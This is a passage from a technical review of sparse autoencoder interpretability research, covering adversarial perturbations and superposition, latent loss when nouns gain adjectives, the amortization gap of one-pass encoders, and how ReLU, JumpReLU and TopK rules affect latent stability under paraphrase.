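Wᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. In effect, each piece of evidence changes according to how far its direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions, even if it concerns neither class. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions averaged zero.

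When the network had one dimension per class, it learned directions at right angles, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any strength they tried. Packing in more classes steadily lowered the accuracy under attack:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

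This is strong evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say it may not be necessary, and their experiments with image classifiers support this. They placed a narrow layer just before the output of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and measured how each attack affected the classes it did not target. When this layer had 2 dimensions, overlap between the class directions predicted these side effects well (a correlation of 0.89), but with 10 dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16.

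Yet the classifiers with 10 dimensions were hardly any safer. The average overlap between class directions was 0.12, compared with 0.61 at 2 dimensions, but accuracy under attack was only 13.8%, compared with 11.5%. Overlap at that layer determined what the attacks looked like much more than whether they succeeded. (Features may still overlap in earlier layers, so this does not clear superposition as a whole.)

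The attacks on all these toy networks target the network's own readout, with no SAE involved, so they show interference changing the network's computation. They make it plausible that some of the edits found by Li and colleagues moved the language model's activations through interference, but they don't show that this happened, because Li and colleagues searched for edits that changed the SAE's code, not the model's output.

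Gorton and Lewis also found that an attack with many gradient steps raised the average number of active latents in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351, so on average at least 225 latents per input switched on. In earlier stages the increase was between 12% and 39%. A simpler attack with one gradient step raised the last-stage count only to 128. Gorton and Lewis had predicted an increase, reasoning that each feature activated through interference can be used to attack others in the next layer. That may be right, but a one-pass encoder given an unusual activation could also switch on latents whose features are absent. A frozen-dictionary swap would show how many of the extra latents stay active.

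### Latents lost when a noun gains an adjective

Latents can switch off after an ordinary change in wording, without any attack on the model. Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective switches off 20 to 60% of a noun's latents. They used 200 nouns with up to five compatible adjectives each, put each phrase into a fixed sentence, so that "This is a shovel" became "This is a yellow shovel", and compared the latents active on the noun's tokens. If latents behaved like independent labels, "yellow" would add some latents and leave those for "shovel" in place.

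They first checked that SAEs can behave this way when features overlap. They generated artificial activations from known directions, trained SAEs on them, and compared the latents for a pair of features with the combined latents for each feature alone. With up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, the two sets mostly agreed, typically scoring between 0.8 and 1 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement. The same held for 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions once the SAE was wide enough. Superposition therefore does not inevitably make latents vanish. But the test was an easy one, because they optimised the directions to be nearly perpendicular and combined at most two features at once.

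In real models, by contrast, a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's latents in deeper layers, and adding more adjectives increased the loss by roughly another 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually switched off the most latents. This may be because it changes the word just before the noun from "a" to an adjective, which should switch off any latent that responds to a noun directly after an article. Bolik and colleagues likewise suggest that the model may treat a noun with no adjective quite differently from one with an adjective.

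Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the activations of all preceding layers and found that many of the lost latents had been active earlier. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, the smallest Gemma model they tested, this was true of about 60% of the lost latents, usually on the noun itself. The model may have used the corresponding features in those earlier layers and then stopped representing them, in which case the latents were lost because the activation itself changed.

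They then looked at the scores of these previously active latents at the layer where the latents were lost. They called a score near-zero if it was between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's JumpReLU threshold, and negative if it was below −θ. On the noun, about 80% of the scores were near-zero and few were negative. This counts against the idea that the adjective's features point strongly against the noun's latents and push their scores far below zero.

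With a threshold of 0.35, a latent that drops from 0.36 to 0.34 counts as near-zero, and so does one that drops from 5 to 0. A near-zero count therefore does not show that the latents only just missed their thresholds. The small drop would be a flip at the edge of the activation rule, while the large one would mean that the activation had lost something. Telling them apart requires knowing how far the latent was above its threshold before the adjective was added.

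The pattern held for the Gemma models and largely for Llama 3.1 8B, but in Mistral 7B almost all of the lost latents had negative scores, and in GPT-2 small neither category accounted for many of them. The activation rules may explain some of this variation. The Mistral SAEs use ReLU, so a latent is inactive only if its score is zero or less, and Bolik and colleagues had to choose a cutoff, 0.1, in place of a learned threshold. An inactive latent in these SAEs therefore counts as near zero only if it scores between −0.1 and 0, whereas an inactive JumpReLU latent can also score anywhere from 0 up to its threshold. The GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, so a latent can score well above 0.1 and still be inactive because others score higher, in which case it would fit neither category.

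### Simulating the adjective

To test whether interference could explain the losses, Bolik and colleagues replaced the adjective with random latents. They took the activation h on a noun, picked n atoms dᵢ at random from the SAE's dictionary, and added them with random weights αᵢ:

h_sim = h + ||h|| · p/||p||, where p = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₙdₙ

They then ran the encoder on h_sim and counted how many of the noun's original latents had switched off. In separate runs, the weights were all positive, all negative, or mixed. They used up to 2,000 atoms at a time and averaged over 50 random draws per noun. Positive weights imitate adding new features. If that alone switches off the noun's latents, the cause must be overlap, because the original activation is still there in full.

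In the Gemma models, positive weights caused losses about as large as those from real adjectives in some layers, so interference can produce losses of the right size. Mixed and negative weights caused few losses in these models. But the simulated losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real ones increased with depth. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all three kinds of weights caused heavy losses, even though the losses from real adjectives were similar across all the models. Bolik and colleagues concluded that interference probably contributes to the real losses but does not fully explain them.

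That conclusion is reasonable, but the simulation does not show how large the contribution is. The formula always moves the activation by a distance equal to its own length, and a real adjective may move it much less. The simulation also uses random atoms, while training determines how the features of "yellow" and "shovel" overlap. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, features that often occurred together in pairs ended up at right angles to each other. If something similar happens in language models, adjectives would interfere with their nouns less than random atoms do.

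Adding so many atoms with positive weights also amplifies any direction they share. The shared part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of atoms, n, while the differences between atoms partly cancel and grow only with √n. With 1,500 atoms and weights between 0 and 10, the shared part would be over three times as long as the rest if the mean of the atoms had length 0.1. The simulation's results may therefore reflect one shared direction more than the effect of many separate features.

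The simulation also cannot separate the model's contribution to the flips from the encoder's. The original activation remains part of h_sim, so a better decoder might still find the noun's latents. If it did, their loss would be due to cross-talk in the encoder. The model also never processes the added features, so the simulation leaves out any interference in the model's own computation. Replacing the encoder with a better decoder while keeping the dictionary frozen, on both the simulated and the real activations, would show how many of the lost latents that decoder could recover.

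Bolik and colleagues considered one other explanation, feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a more general one. For instance, a latent for tools might switch off because one for yellow tools has switched on. Matryoshka SAEs should reduce absorption because their training encourages them to keep general latents. They must reconstruct the activation using only the first part of the dictionary, then a larger part, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If absorption caused most of the losses, these SAEs should have lost noticeably fewer latents than others. They showed broadly similar trends, so Bolik and colleagues judged absorption an incomplete explanation.

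The comparison is limited because every Matryoshka SAE in the study was trained on a Gemma 3 model, while every other SAE was trained on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. Matryoshka training could have prevented many losses in Gemma without the comparison showing it. Settling the question would require a Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary one trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same activation rule and a similar number of active latents.

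## The amortization gap of a one-pass encoder

A one-pass encoder has only a single linear step in which to correct for overlap between features, and the amortization gap measures what this costs. For a fixed dictionary D, write the sparse coding objective as

Q(z; h) = ||h − Dz||² + λ||z||₁

Mencattini and colleagues define the gap of an encoder f on an activation h as

gap(h) = Q(f(h); h) − min over z of Q(z; h)

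The gap is never negative, because the minimum is taken over all codes, including the one the encoder returns. In the pentagon, when only feature 1 is active, with strength 1 and λ = 0.1, the ReLU encoder without a bias has a gap of about 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10.

The term "amortization gap" comes from work on variational autoencoders. These models explain each input by unobserved variables, and need a probability distribution over those variables for every input. The exact distribution usually takes too much computation to find, so researchers approximate it with the closest member of a simpler family. An optimiser could search for that member separately for each input, but a variational autoencoder trains an encoder to predict it, which spreads (amortizes) the computation over the whole training set. The amortization gap is the loss from using the encoder's prediction instead of the best member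 of the family. It excludes the loss from using a simpler family, which no encoder could remove.

In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learned ISTA, an amortized method for sparse coding. ISTA solves the sparse coding problem iteratively, and learned ISTA turns a fixed number of its steps into network layers and trains their weights. Vompa points out that a ReLU SAE encoder resembles learned ISTA without the iterative refinement. If the codes start at zero and must be non-negative, ISTA's first step is, up to a constant factor, the ReLU encoder that is exact when the atoms are at right angles. Only the later steps subtract what the active latents already account for.

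### Two meanings of the gap

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* defines the amortization gap differently, as the difference in how accurately an encoder and a per-input method recover the true code, for instance in whether they mark the right features as active. This gap in recovery can be large when the gap in the objective is small, and vice versa.

When only feature 1 is active in the pentagon example, the JumpReLU encoder returns the true code, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). It still has a gap of 0.0025, because the L1 penalty gives 0.95 a slightly lower loss than 1. If features 2 and 5 are instead both active at strength 1, they produce the same activation as feature 1 at strength 0.62. The lowest-loss code then has only latent 1 active, at 0.57, with a loss of 0.06, while the true code has a loss of 0.20. An encoder would therefore have a gap of 0.14 if it returned the true code and zero if it returned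 the lowest-loss code, which is wrong.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers cannot measure how well an autoencoder recovers them and can compute only the gap in the objective. A small gap is some evidence that the encoder works well, but it does not show that the code with the best objective value is the right one.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* also argues that the recovery gap depends on the data. The gap may be small on inputs like those in the training set and grow when familiar features appear in new combinations. Suppose the training data pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never 1 with 3. An encoder fitted to those pairs may do worse on 1 with 3 than a per-input method, which uses only the activation and the dictionary. The average gap on ordinary text may therefore understate the gap on edits found by search.

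### The theorem

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder must have a gap even where perfect recovery is possible. Their setting has N features, at most K of them active at once, with K at least 2. A linear map compresses the N strengths into M dimensions, where M is less than N but at least K log(N/K). The map must also have the restricted isometry property, which means that it nearly preserves the length of every sparse code:

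(1 − δ)||z||² ≤ ||Dz||² ≤ (1 + δ)||z||²

for some small δ. If this holds for all codes with up to 2K active entries, two different codes with up to K active entries can never produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2K active entries, so the map cannot shrink it to zero. Every activation then has one right answer, unlike in the pentagon, where features 2 and 5 can imitate feature 1.

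In the proof, the encoder has a ReLU and no bias, and it fails unless it recovers the exact strengths (ignoring their signs). The theorem is therefore about recovery, although Mencattini and colleagues, among others, cite it for the gap in the objective.

Three features in a plane are enough to follow the proof. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so any two have an inner product of −0.5 and all three sum to zero. Strengths are non-negative, and at most two features are active at once. Every activation then lies along one direction or between two neighbouring ones, and only one combination of strengths can produce it, so recovery is always possible. This arrangement lacks the restricted isometry property, which also covers negative strengths, but the proof needs that property only to guarantee that a correct answer exists.

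1. Activate each feature alone at strength 1 and write the encoder's scores in a table, with a row for each feature and a column for each latent. The encoder computes all N scores from the same M numbers by a linear map, so the scores lie in a space of at most M dimensions. At most M rows of the table can be linearly independent. With three features in a plane, that means two rows.
2. For the code to be right, each feature's own latent must score exactly 1. Every other latent must score zero or less, so that ReLU removes it.
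3. Now activate features 1 and 2 together, which is allowed because K is at least 2. The encoder is linear up to this point, so the new scores are the sum of two rows. Latent 1 must still score exactly 1, and it already gets 1 from feature 1. Feature 2 must therefore contribute exactly zero to it, since a negative contribution would now lower a score that has to stay at 1. The same goes for every other pair.
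4. The table must then have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. All N of its rows are linearly independent, which contradicts step 1 because N is greater than M.

An encoder whose weights equal the atoms is exact when one feature is active but can fail when two are. Feature 1 alone, at strength 1, gives scores of (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. With feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, the scores are (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), so after ReLU the encoder understates feature 1 and misses feature 2.

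O'Neill and colleagues state that the theorem extends to encoders with biases. In the three-feature case, latent 1 must equal t whenever feature 1 is active alone at strength t, for every t, so its bias must be zero. Requiring the encoder only to identify which features are active doesn't help, because feature 1 is active throughout a 240-degree wedge, while a threshold on a single linear score divides the plane along a straight line. TopK with k = 2 does pick the right pair whenever two features are active, because the absent feature's latent always scores lowest, but in the example above it would give latent 2 a value of −0.1.

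A related result has the same exception for TopK. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider features that are independently present or absent, with Gaussian noise added to the activation. The noise makes it impossible to be certain which features are present, so the target is the probability that each one is. If a latent's atom overlaps another atom without being parallel to it, no function of a single linear score gives that probability for every activation.

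Their example is a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely and so makes the sprinkler less likely, even though sprinklers do not wet roofs. How much the roof should count depends on how wet the lawn is, and a score with fixed weights cannot adjust for that. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, because a TopK latent's activity depends on all the other scores. Two overlapping atoms are enough for the result to apply, so by this standard overlap limits a one-pass encoder even without superposition, when there are no more features than dimensions.

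### How much room a linear readout needs

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues shows that the encoder fails on some codes, but not on how many or by how much. In an appendix, they contrast this worst-case claim with earlier results on shallow autoencoders. Those results show that a one-pass encoder can recover the right support with high probability, assuming that its weights start close to the true dictionary and that codes come from a random distribution. Both findings can hold because an encoder can succeed on most codes and still fail on some. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers or to methods that refine the code repeatedly.

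How often the encoder fails depends largely on how crowded the space is, and the three-feature plane is extremely crowded. If two features are active with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the encoder above misses the weaker one whenever it is less than half as strong as the other, which happens half the time.

The estimates in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* for a model with a million features, 100 of them active at once, come from two formulas. With natural logarithms, they are

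sparse recovery: K log(N/K) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920

linear recovery: (K²/log K) × log(N/K) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 ≈ 20,000

The second is larger by a factor of K/log K, or about 22, so a linear readout's disadvantage grows with the number of active features. Its K² comes from the worst case, where K active features each overlap an absent one by μ and all shift its readout in the same direction, producing a false reading of Kμ. To keep that error below ε, μ must be below ε/K. Random directions in M dimensions overlap by around 1/√M, so M has to grow at least as fast as K²/ε².

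The lower bound proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* still applies when the encoder's weights are trained separately from the decoder's because, as Shi and colleagues note, it holds even when the readout directions can differ from the feature directions. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that even with the best possible decoder, linear compression in general needs at least on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions.

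Neither figure is precise. Both formulas leave out unknown constants, in effect setting them to one. The lower bound for linear recovery also assumes that K is at most of the order of log N, and here K is 100 while log N is about 14, so 20,000 is an extrapolation. Constants can matter a great deal. Vompa's guarantee for a fixed set of active features has its constants written out:

M ≥ (2K/ε²) × log(2N/p)

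where p is the chance of failure and there is no noise. For the same million features, an error below 0.5 on every one of them with 99% probability would take about 15,300 dimensions. That is a sufficient number and probably a generous one, but it is much closer to 20,000 than to 920.

Requiring every feature to be right is a strict standard, though. Suppose the million directions are random, the space has 4,096 dimensions, and the 100 active features all have strength 1. The interference on each readout is then typically about √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. With a threshold of 0.7, a simple inner-product encoder would miss about 3 of the 100 active features and switch on about 4 absent ones. Most of each code would be right, although almost no code would be entirely correct. The encoder would miss weaker features much more often, and would nearly always miss one of strength 0.3.

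Vompa places standard SAEs in the linear regime, arguing that a monotonic function such as ReLU cannot correct a bad linear score. If latent i scores higher on some input without its feature than on some input with it, no threshold can separate the two. But this argument is again about separating every input. When features are sparse, a ReLU encoder can still detect them correctly on nearly all inputs, as with the two opposite features on a single line.

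### Measuring the gap in artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues compared four ways of computing codes on artificial data with N = 16 features in M = 8 dimensions and K = 3 features active at a time. The first was a standard SAE. The second replaced the SAE's encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer between activation and code. The third, sparse coding, optimised each code separately and learned its own dictionary. The fourth, SAE with inference-time optimization, kept the SAE's dictionary and optimised only the codes, so it is a frozen-dictionary swap.

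Each method's latents were matched to the true features, and its score is the average absolute correlation between their values, where 1 is perfect. The comparison was run three times, with different parts of the problem already solved each time.

When the encoders are trained directly on the true codes, the dictionary plays no part, so only the encoder's form matters. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, beat the SAE's encoder by about 0.1. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. This is the cleanest evidence for the gap because both encoders had the same targets and data.

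With the true dictionary instead, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and inference-time optimization, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest. So when the dictionary is correct, a better search over its atoms finds better codes.

When neither was supplied, as in practice, most of that advantage disappeared. The codes from the SAE, the MLP and inference-time optimization scored about the same, while those from sparse coding scored more than 10% higher. Sparse coding and the MLP also learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's. Optimizing codes over the SAE's own atoms gained little, which fits the finding in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the learned dictionary limits recovery.

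When O'Neill and colleagues varied N, M and K, sparse coding beat the SAE in almost every setting, and by more where theory predicts that recovery is possible. We would expect this pattern if the SAE were failing at solvable problems, because a better method has less to gain where no method can recover the code. Sparse coding's lead shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models.

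O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that these were basic implementations. The SAEs used neither JumpReLU nor TopK, and the inference-time optimization did not use stronger algorithms such as matching pursuit. The correlation score also depends on how accurate the latents' values are, so it does not directly count how many latents were wrongly on or off.

### Measuring the gap on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three models, each with 16,896 latents, on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small from 406 million tokens of web text. The iterative method here was the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which ran 100 steps of sparse inference for each batch. To judge interpretability, they had GPT-4o explain 500 latents from each model. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each explanation to predict where the latent would activate. They scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision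 and recall.

| | SAE | MLP encoder | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average active latents | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Latents that never activate | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median F1 of explanations | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The MLP used fewer active latents than the SAE but reconstructed activations more accurately, and its latents were much easier to explain. This is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder would find features nobody can interpret. It is weaker evidence that the encoder caused the SAE's worse results, because each model learned its own dictionary and a fifth of the MLP's latents were dead.

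LCA had the highest error, but it used about half as many latents as the SAE, so the two are not comparable on error alone. O'Neill and colleagues attribute its low interpretability score to poor tuning. This result does not show that removing amortization helps on a language model. An MLP encoder is still amortized because it predicts every code with one set of trained weights, though the function it uses is more flexible.

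### Reducing amortization in existing SAEs

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute four familiar defects to the shared encoder: dead latents, which never or almost never activate; dense latents, which activate on a large share of tokens; feature splitting, in which several latents divide one concept between them; and feature absorption. In an example of absorption from *A is for Absorption* (2024), a latent for words starting with S stays off for "short" because the latent for "short" already includes the S direction. That paper reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones.

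Sun and colleagues found that making SAEs sparser usually worsened several of these defects at once, and that reducing amortization eased them. A machine-written summary, Papernotes' *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the design. The semi-amortized method starts from the encoder's code and refines it for each activation with a few steps of ISTA. The non-amortized method starts without that code. All methods share one decoder, and λ is set so that they have similar numbers of active latents. The comparison is therefore a frozen-dictionary swap at roughly constant sparsity.

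The summary gives these figures, where splitting is the gain in F1 from using two latents rather than one to detect a concept:

| SAE and method | Normalised error | Dead | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK, ordinary encoder | 1.499 | 0.307 | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK, semi-amortized | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, separate groups of latents | 0.427 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.055 |
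| Gemma, JumpReLU, ordinary encoder | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU, semi-amortized | 0.236 | 0.086 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Semi-amortized inference improved every measure in both models, sometimes by a large margin. But the Pythia SAE started with an error of 1.499. Under the usual normalisation, predicting the average activation every time gives an error of 1, so this SAE was doing worse than that. Repairing its codes may reveal little about SAEs that work normally.

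The fall in absorption from 0.923 to zero is also hard to explain. Suppose the activation for "short" is g + p, where g and p are orthogonal unit vectors and g is the direction for starting with S. Suppose also that the SAE has one atom along g and another along g + p. The best sparse code uses only the second atom, because adding the first would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it would increase the sparsity penalty. Accurate sparse inference would therefore keep the general latent (the one for g) off, whereas an encoder that took plain inner products would give it a score of 1 and probably switch it on. So if the dictionary has already absorbed a feature, better inference over the same atoms should preserve the absorption. The drop may have more to do with the particular SAE, or with how the metric responds to a change of method, than with amortization.

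The "separate groups" row is LocA-SAE, which Sun and colleagues propose as a compromise that needs less computation. It averages the directions of the activations that switch each latent on, then sorts the latents into eight groups by how much those directions vary. Each group gets its own encoder and its own TopK limit, and training continues. However, every latent in an ordinary SAE already has its own row of encoder weights. If the group encoders are also single linear maps, as in a standard SAE, placing them side by side gives one linear map of the same form. The improvement would then have to come from the separate TopK limits, which change the activation rule, or from the extra training.

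Papernotes also reports that the average gap in the objective fell during training while the defects got worse. An encoder can therefore get closer to the best code under the objective while its latents become less useful. Similarly, the pentagon encoder with a gap of zero could still identify the wrong feature.

### Errors that cause flips and errors that do not

These experiments measure error rather than flips, because none of them compares the codes of two nearby activations. Error limits the number of unwarranted flips but doesn't determine it. If a feature is present both before and after an edit, or absent both times, its latent flips only when the encoder is wrong on exactly one of the two activations. A latent that is wrong on 5% of the original activations and 5% of the edited ones can therefore make unwarranted flips in at most 10% of pairs, and it makes none if both sets of errors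 fall on the same pairs.

The three-feature plane provides examples of error and fragility coming apart. Use the ReLU encoder whose weights equal the atoms, and keep feature 1 at strength 1 throughout:

| Change | Correct code | Encoder's code |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 rises from 0.40 to 0.45 | Latents 1 and 2 stay on | Only latent 1 is on, both times |
| Feature 2 rises from 0.49 to 0.51 | Latents 1 and 2 stay on | Latent 2 switches on |
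| Feature 3 at 0.05 replaces feature 2 at 0.05 | Latent 2 switches off, latent 3 switches on | Only latent 1 is on, both times |

In the top row, the encoder's code is wrong but stable. In the bottom row, it is more stable than the correct code because the encoder is insensitive to faint features, so a more accurate method would add two flips. Therefore, even if we accept the results of O'Neill and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, they do not imply that replacing the encoder would make latents more stable.

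They also leave open how to count flips for the replacement. In the GPT-2 experiment, none of the LCA values was exactly zero, so O'Neill and colleagues treated anything below 0.00001 as inactive. A latent whose value crossed that threshold would count as a flip, even if the change had a negligible effect on the reconstruction.

Only the middle row contains a flip that the encoder causes. The encoder misses feature 2 at both 0.40 and 0.49, but the score of latent 2 is 0.1 below zero at 0.40 and only 0.01 below zero at 0.49, so a much smaller change is enough to switch it on at 0.49.

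## Activation thresholds and the TopK cutoff

How small a change can flip a latent depends on how far its score lies from the point where the activation rule would switch it off. For an active latent this distance is the active margin, and each rule defines it differently:

| Rule | Active margin of latent i | Value just before switching off |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | aᵢ | close to 0 |
| JumpReLU | aᵢ − θᵢ | close to θᵢ |
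| TopK | aᵢ − c, where c is the highest score outside the top k | close to c |

Under ReLU, a latent's value shrinks to zero before the latent switches off, so the flip barely changes the reconstruction. A JumpReLU latent jumps directly from its threshold to zero. A TopK latent drops from the cutoff value c to zero just as another latent jumps from zero to c.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can switch off only if its own score falls. A TopK latent can switch off while its score stays the same or even rises, as long as a competitor's score rises more. For latent j to overtake latent i, the activation has to move by at least

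||h′ − h|| ≥ (aᵢ − aⱼ) / ||eᵢ − eⱼ||

where eᵢ and eⱼ are their rows of encoder weights.

Many TopK SAEs also apply a ReLU to the selected scores, so a latent in the top k with a negative score is still inactive. Gao and colleagues found that the ReLU did not visibly change training, because the k highest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of k. Huang and colleagues found that the kth score is often negative when k is large, which affects how to interpret some of their results.

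### One set of scores under three rules

If an SAE has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder weights equal those atoms, the activation (0.6, 0.8) gives them scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Rule | Code | Smallest displacement that causes a flip |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0.6 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.9 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.316 |

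JumpReLU and TopK return the same code, but changing TopK's code takes a displacement three times as large. Shrinking the activation by a tenth, to (0.54, 0.72), lowers latent 3's score to 0.9 and switches it off under JumpReLU. TopK keeps it on because the other two scores shrink as well. For latent 2 to tie with latent 3, the activation has to move as far as (0.3, 0.9), where both score 0.9. Both methods use the same dictionary and linear step, so the difference comes entirely from the rule that selects the active latents.

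ReLU is the least fragile of the three activation functions and the least accurate. All three latents contribute to the reconstruction, which makes it twice as long as the actual activation.

In this plane, a TopK latent can also switch off even though its score doesn't drop. If the activation moves at right angles to atom 3, towards atom 2, the score of latent 3 stays at exactly 1, but beyond a displacement of 0.333 latent 2 scores higher and replaces it. JumpReLU would keep latent 3 on, but it would also switch on latent 2 after a displacement of 0.167.

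TopK's advantage in the table is to be expected if all encoder rows have unit length and JumpReLU, with one threshold shared by all latents, gives the same code as TopK. The shared threshold lies between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one, so at least one of these scores is within half the gap of the threshold, and a displacement of about half the gap can cause a flip. A flip in TopK needs a displacement of at least the gap divided by ||eᵢ − eⱼ||, which is at least half the gap because two unit vectors are at most 2 apart. But real JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, which removes this guarantee because a latent's threshold can be far from the scores it usually gets.

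### The rules as one step of sparse coding

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all three rules from sparse coding. They start from a code of all zeros and take one step of the proximal gradient method, the family of algorithms that includes ISTA. With a step size of 1 and no biases, the step computes the scores a = Dᵀh and then solves

minimise over z ≥ 0: ½||z − a||² + λR(z)

where R is the sparsity penalty. The choice of R determines the rule.

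- If R is the L1 norm, the solution is zᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − λ), which is ReLU with a negative bias.
- If R is the number of active latents, keeping a latent costs λ and dropping it costs ½aᵢ². It is worth keeping only if aᵢ exceeds √(2λ), so the solution is JumpReLU with that threshold.
- If R forbids more than k active latents and costs nothing otherwise, the solution is TopK.

The threshold of 0.9 in the plane corresponds to λ = 0.405. At a score of exactly 0.9, keeping the latent at 0.9 and setting it to zero give the same loss.

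This derivation shows that two effects grouped under the phrase "one-pass encoder" have different causes. Stopping after one step leaves interference in the scores. The jump comes from the penalty and would occur however many steps the method took. Iterative methods also have cutoffs, in their rules for when to stop adding latents.

Trained thresholds reflect the same trade-off between reconstruction error and the penalty λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the average loss stops moving a threshold when switching the latent off at that score would raise the reconstruction error by λ on average, or when no scores fall near the threshold. A flip at the threshold therefore changes the training loss little on average, and the loss does not directly penalize scores for lying close to the threshold.

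Zhu and colleagues also use the framework to design a rule called AbsTopK that keeps the k scores of largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. In one of their SAEs, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. An ordinary SAE would need two latents for this, so changing the word would count as two flips. With AbsTopK it would count as none, because the latent is active in both sentences.

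### Which latents drop out under paraphrase

Huang and colleagues tested whether the active margin predicts real flips. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase short web texts and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. They ran both versions through GPT-2 small, averaged the layer 8 activations over the tokens of each text, and fed the averages to a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128. They sorted the latents selected on the original text into eight equal groups by margin.

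In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% of latents left the active set when the text was paraphrased. That share fell steadily with distance from the cutoff, to 44.7% in the fifth group and 0.6% in the farthest. The average rank went from 120 to 156 in the nearest group, but only from 10 to 13 in the farthest.

The 94.1% probably overstates how often active latents switch off. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include every latent in the top 128, even those with negative scores that the ReLU had already set to zero. Huang and colleagues also report the chance that a latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed, which would be 0.5 if margins predicted nothing. It was 0.728 at this layer and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six others. The rates in the eight groups would imply about 0.90, so the two results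 probably count different sets of latents. Margins do predict which latents drop out, but 0.728 is the safer estimate of how well.

A check on a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B avoids this problem, because a JumpReLU latent above its threshold is always active:

| Average margin on the original | Average margin on the paraphrase | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.34 | 61.8% |
| 0.37 | −0.02 | 48.5% |
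| 0.94 | 0.54 | 28.6% |
| 2.13 | 1.68 | 11.3% |
| 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.8% |
| 16.46 | 15.50 | 1.5% |

The quarter of latents with the thinnest margins accounted for over half of the dropouts, so the pattern is not peculiar to TopK.

### Whether a larger k makes latents less stable

Huang and colleagues tested three SAE widths and three values of k. A larger k made rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations) less stable under paraphrase, while width made almost no difference. In the widest SAE, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89, so the codes became less stable even as they became more accurate. Latents active on at least half of activations remained stable in the SAEs they compared.

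They attribute the decline to closely spaced scores at the cutoff. They call an activation near-cutoff if its kth and (k+1)th highest scores differ by less than 0.01. The share of near-cutoff activations rose from 10% to 27% and then to 54% as k grew.

Some of the decline may come from averaging over a different set of latents. A larger k adds latents with lower scores, which exceed the cutoff by only a small margin. Suppose two latents score 1 and 0.6, and raising k lowers the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.5. The stronger latent's margin grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so it is harder to push out of the active set. The weaker latent becomes active with a margin of only 0.1. The average stability of active latents can then fall even though no latent has become less stable. In the SAE with k = 128, the quarter of selected latents with the widest margins left the set in about 4% of cases.

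This could also explain why *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports the opposite effect. In JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, latents activated more reliably on similar texts when the SAE used more latents at a time, and a noisier comparison of seven SAE architectures showed broadly the same trend. That study takes two-thirds of each latent's examples from the texts that activate it most strongly, and such examples clear a lower activation threshold by a wider margin. Huang and colleagues count weak activations as well.

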